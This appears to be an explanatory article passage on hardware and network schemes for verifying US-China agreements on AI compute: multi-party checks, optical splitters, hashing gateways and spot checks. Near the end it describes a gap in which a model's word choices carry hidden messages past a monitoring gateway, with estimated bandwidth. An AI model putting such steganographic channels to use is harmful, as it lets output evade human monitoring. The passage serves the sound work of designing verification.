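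*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that building a facility both sides trust might take years of collaboration. Both sides would need confidence that nobody in the supply chain, from Nvidia to the makers of memory chips, had planted a weakness.

### Designs that need no shared trust in a chip

In the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya recommends giving up on processors that both countries trust. Arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build such electronics for nuclear treaties, and Cankaya says they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

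Cankaya's alternative uses at least three computer systems with separate supply chains. China trusts one, the United States trusts another, and a third party supplies the third. The systems sit in a sealed area inside the Chinese data centre, rerun a sample of the work and compare verdicts. Nothing leaves unless all three verdicts match, so a false verdict would have to get past both the system China trusts and the one the United States trusts.

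Extra chips make forgery harder but create more places where a secret can leak, as with Apple's servers at Google. Cankaya's design therefore controls the wires. An optical splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, gives China a copy of everything that leaves for the United States. Both sides can inspect the splitter under a microscope, because it contains no circuits that could hide a back door.

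Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, apply the same idea to a gateway on a data centre's outside connections. The gateway hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the United States. China keeps the traffic itself, and a splitter lets it confirm that nothing else goes out with the hashes. Later, American inspectors pick hashes at random, and China has to produce the matching data inside a secure facility. If China had misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks would expose it with probability

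1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

Some parts of network traffic have to be unpredictable for security, and anyone who chose them alone could hide messages in them. So the two sides choose them jointly. The Chinese device commits to a secret number, say 0110, and the American device commits to 1011. Both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway writes a 1 wherever the digits differ and a 0 wherever they match, giving 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because each commits before seeing the other's number.

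Nobody has yet tested the complete gateway, which assumes that guards and sensors have ruled out every other connection. It makes the results of secret computing hard to get out of the building but does not directly prevent the computing itself. It also leaves a large gap for leaks, because a model can often word an answer in several ways, and the choice of words can carry a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could escape detection. With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that China controls all the output. Software that always gives the same answer to the same input could close most of the gap, since inspectors could then rerun a request and expect a perfect match.

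Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed room. China would prove that the recorded traffic came from a permitted model without revealing either, and the United States could check the proof on its own computers. Cankaya treats this as a fallback until the proofs become practical. The proofs would cover only the work that China chose to prove, so the gateway and the guards would still have to look for any other work.

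Harack and colleagues would keep confidential computing as one of two parallel systems. Attested chips would produce one set of commitments to the work, and network equipment would produce another. Someone who forged the chips' reports would also have to deceive equipment with a different root of trust. For rivals, this is more defensible than relying on attestation alone, and some of the necessary chips are already in service.

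Even a good system will sometimes report a mismatch when nobody has cheated, because a stray particle can flip a bit in memory or the checking software can handle an unusual case incorrectly. If the two countries excuse every mismatch as a fault, either one can cheat safely, but the agreement won't last if they treat every mismatch as a violation. Cankaya proposes testing how often false alarms occur and agreeing in advance on how much more each side must disclose after a mismatch.
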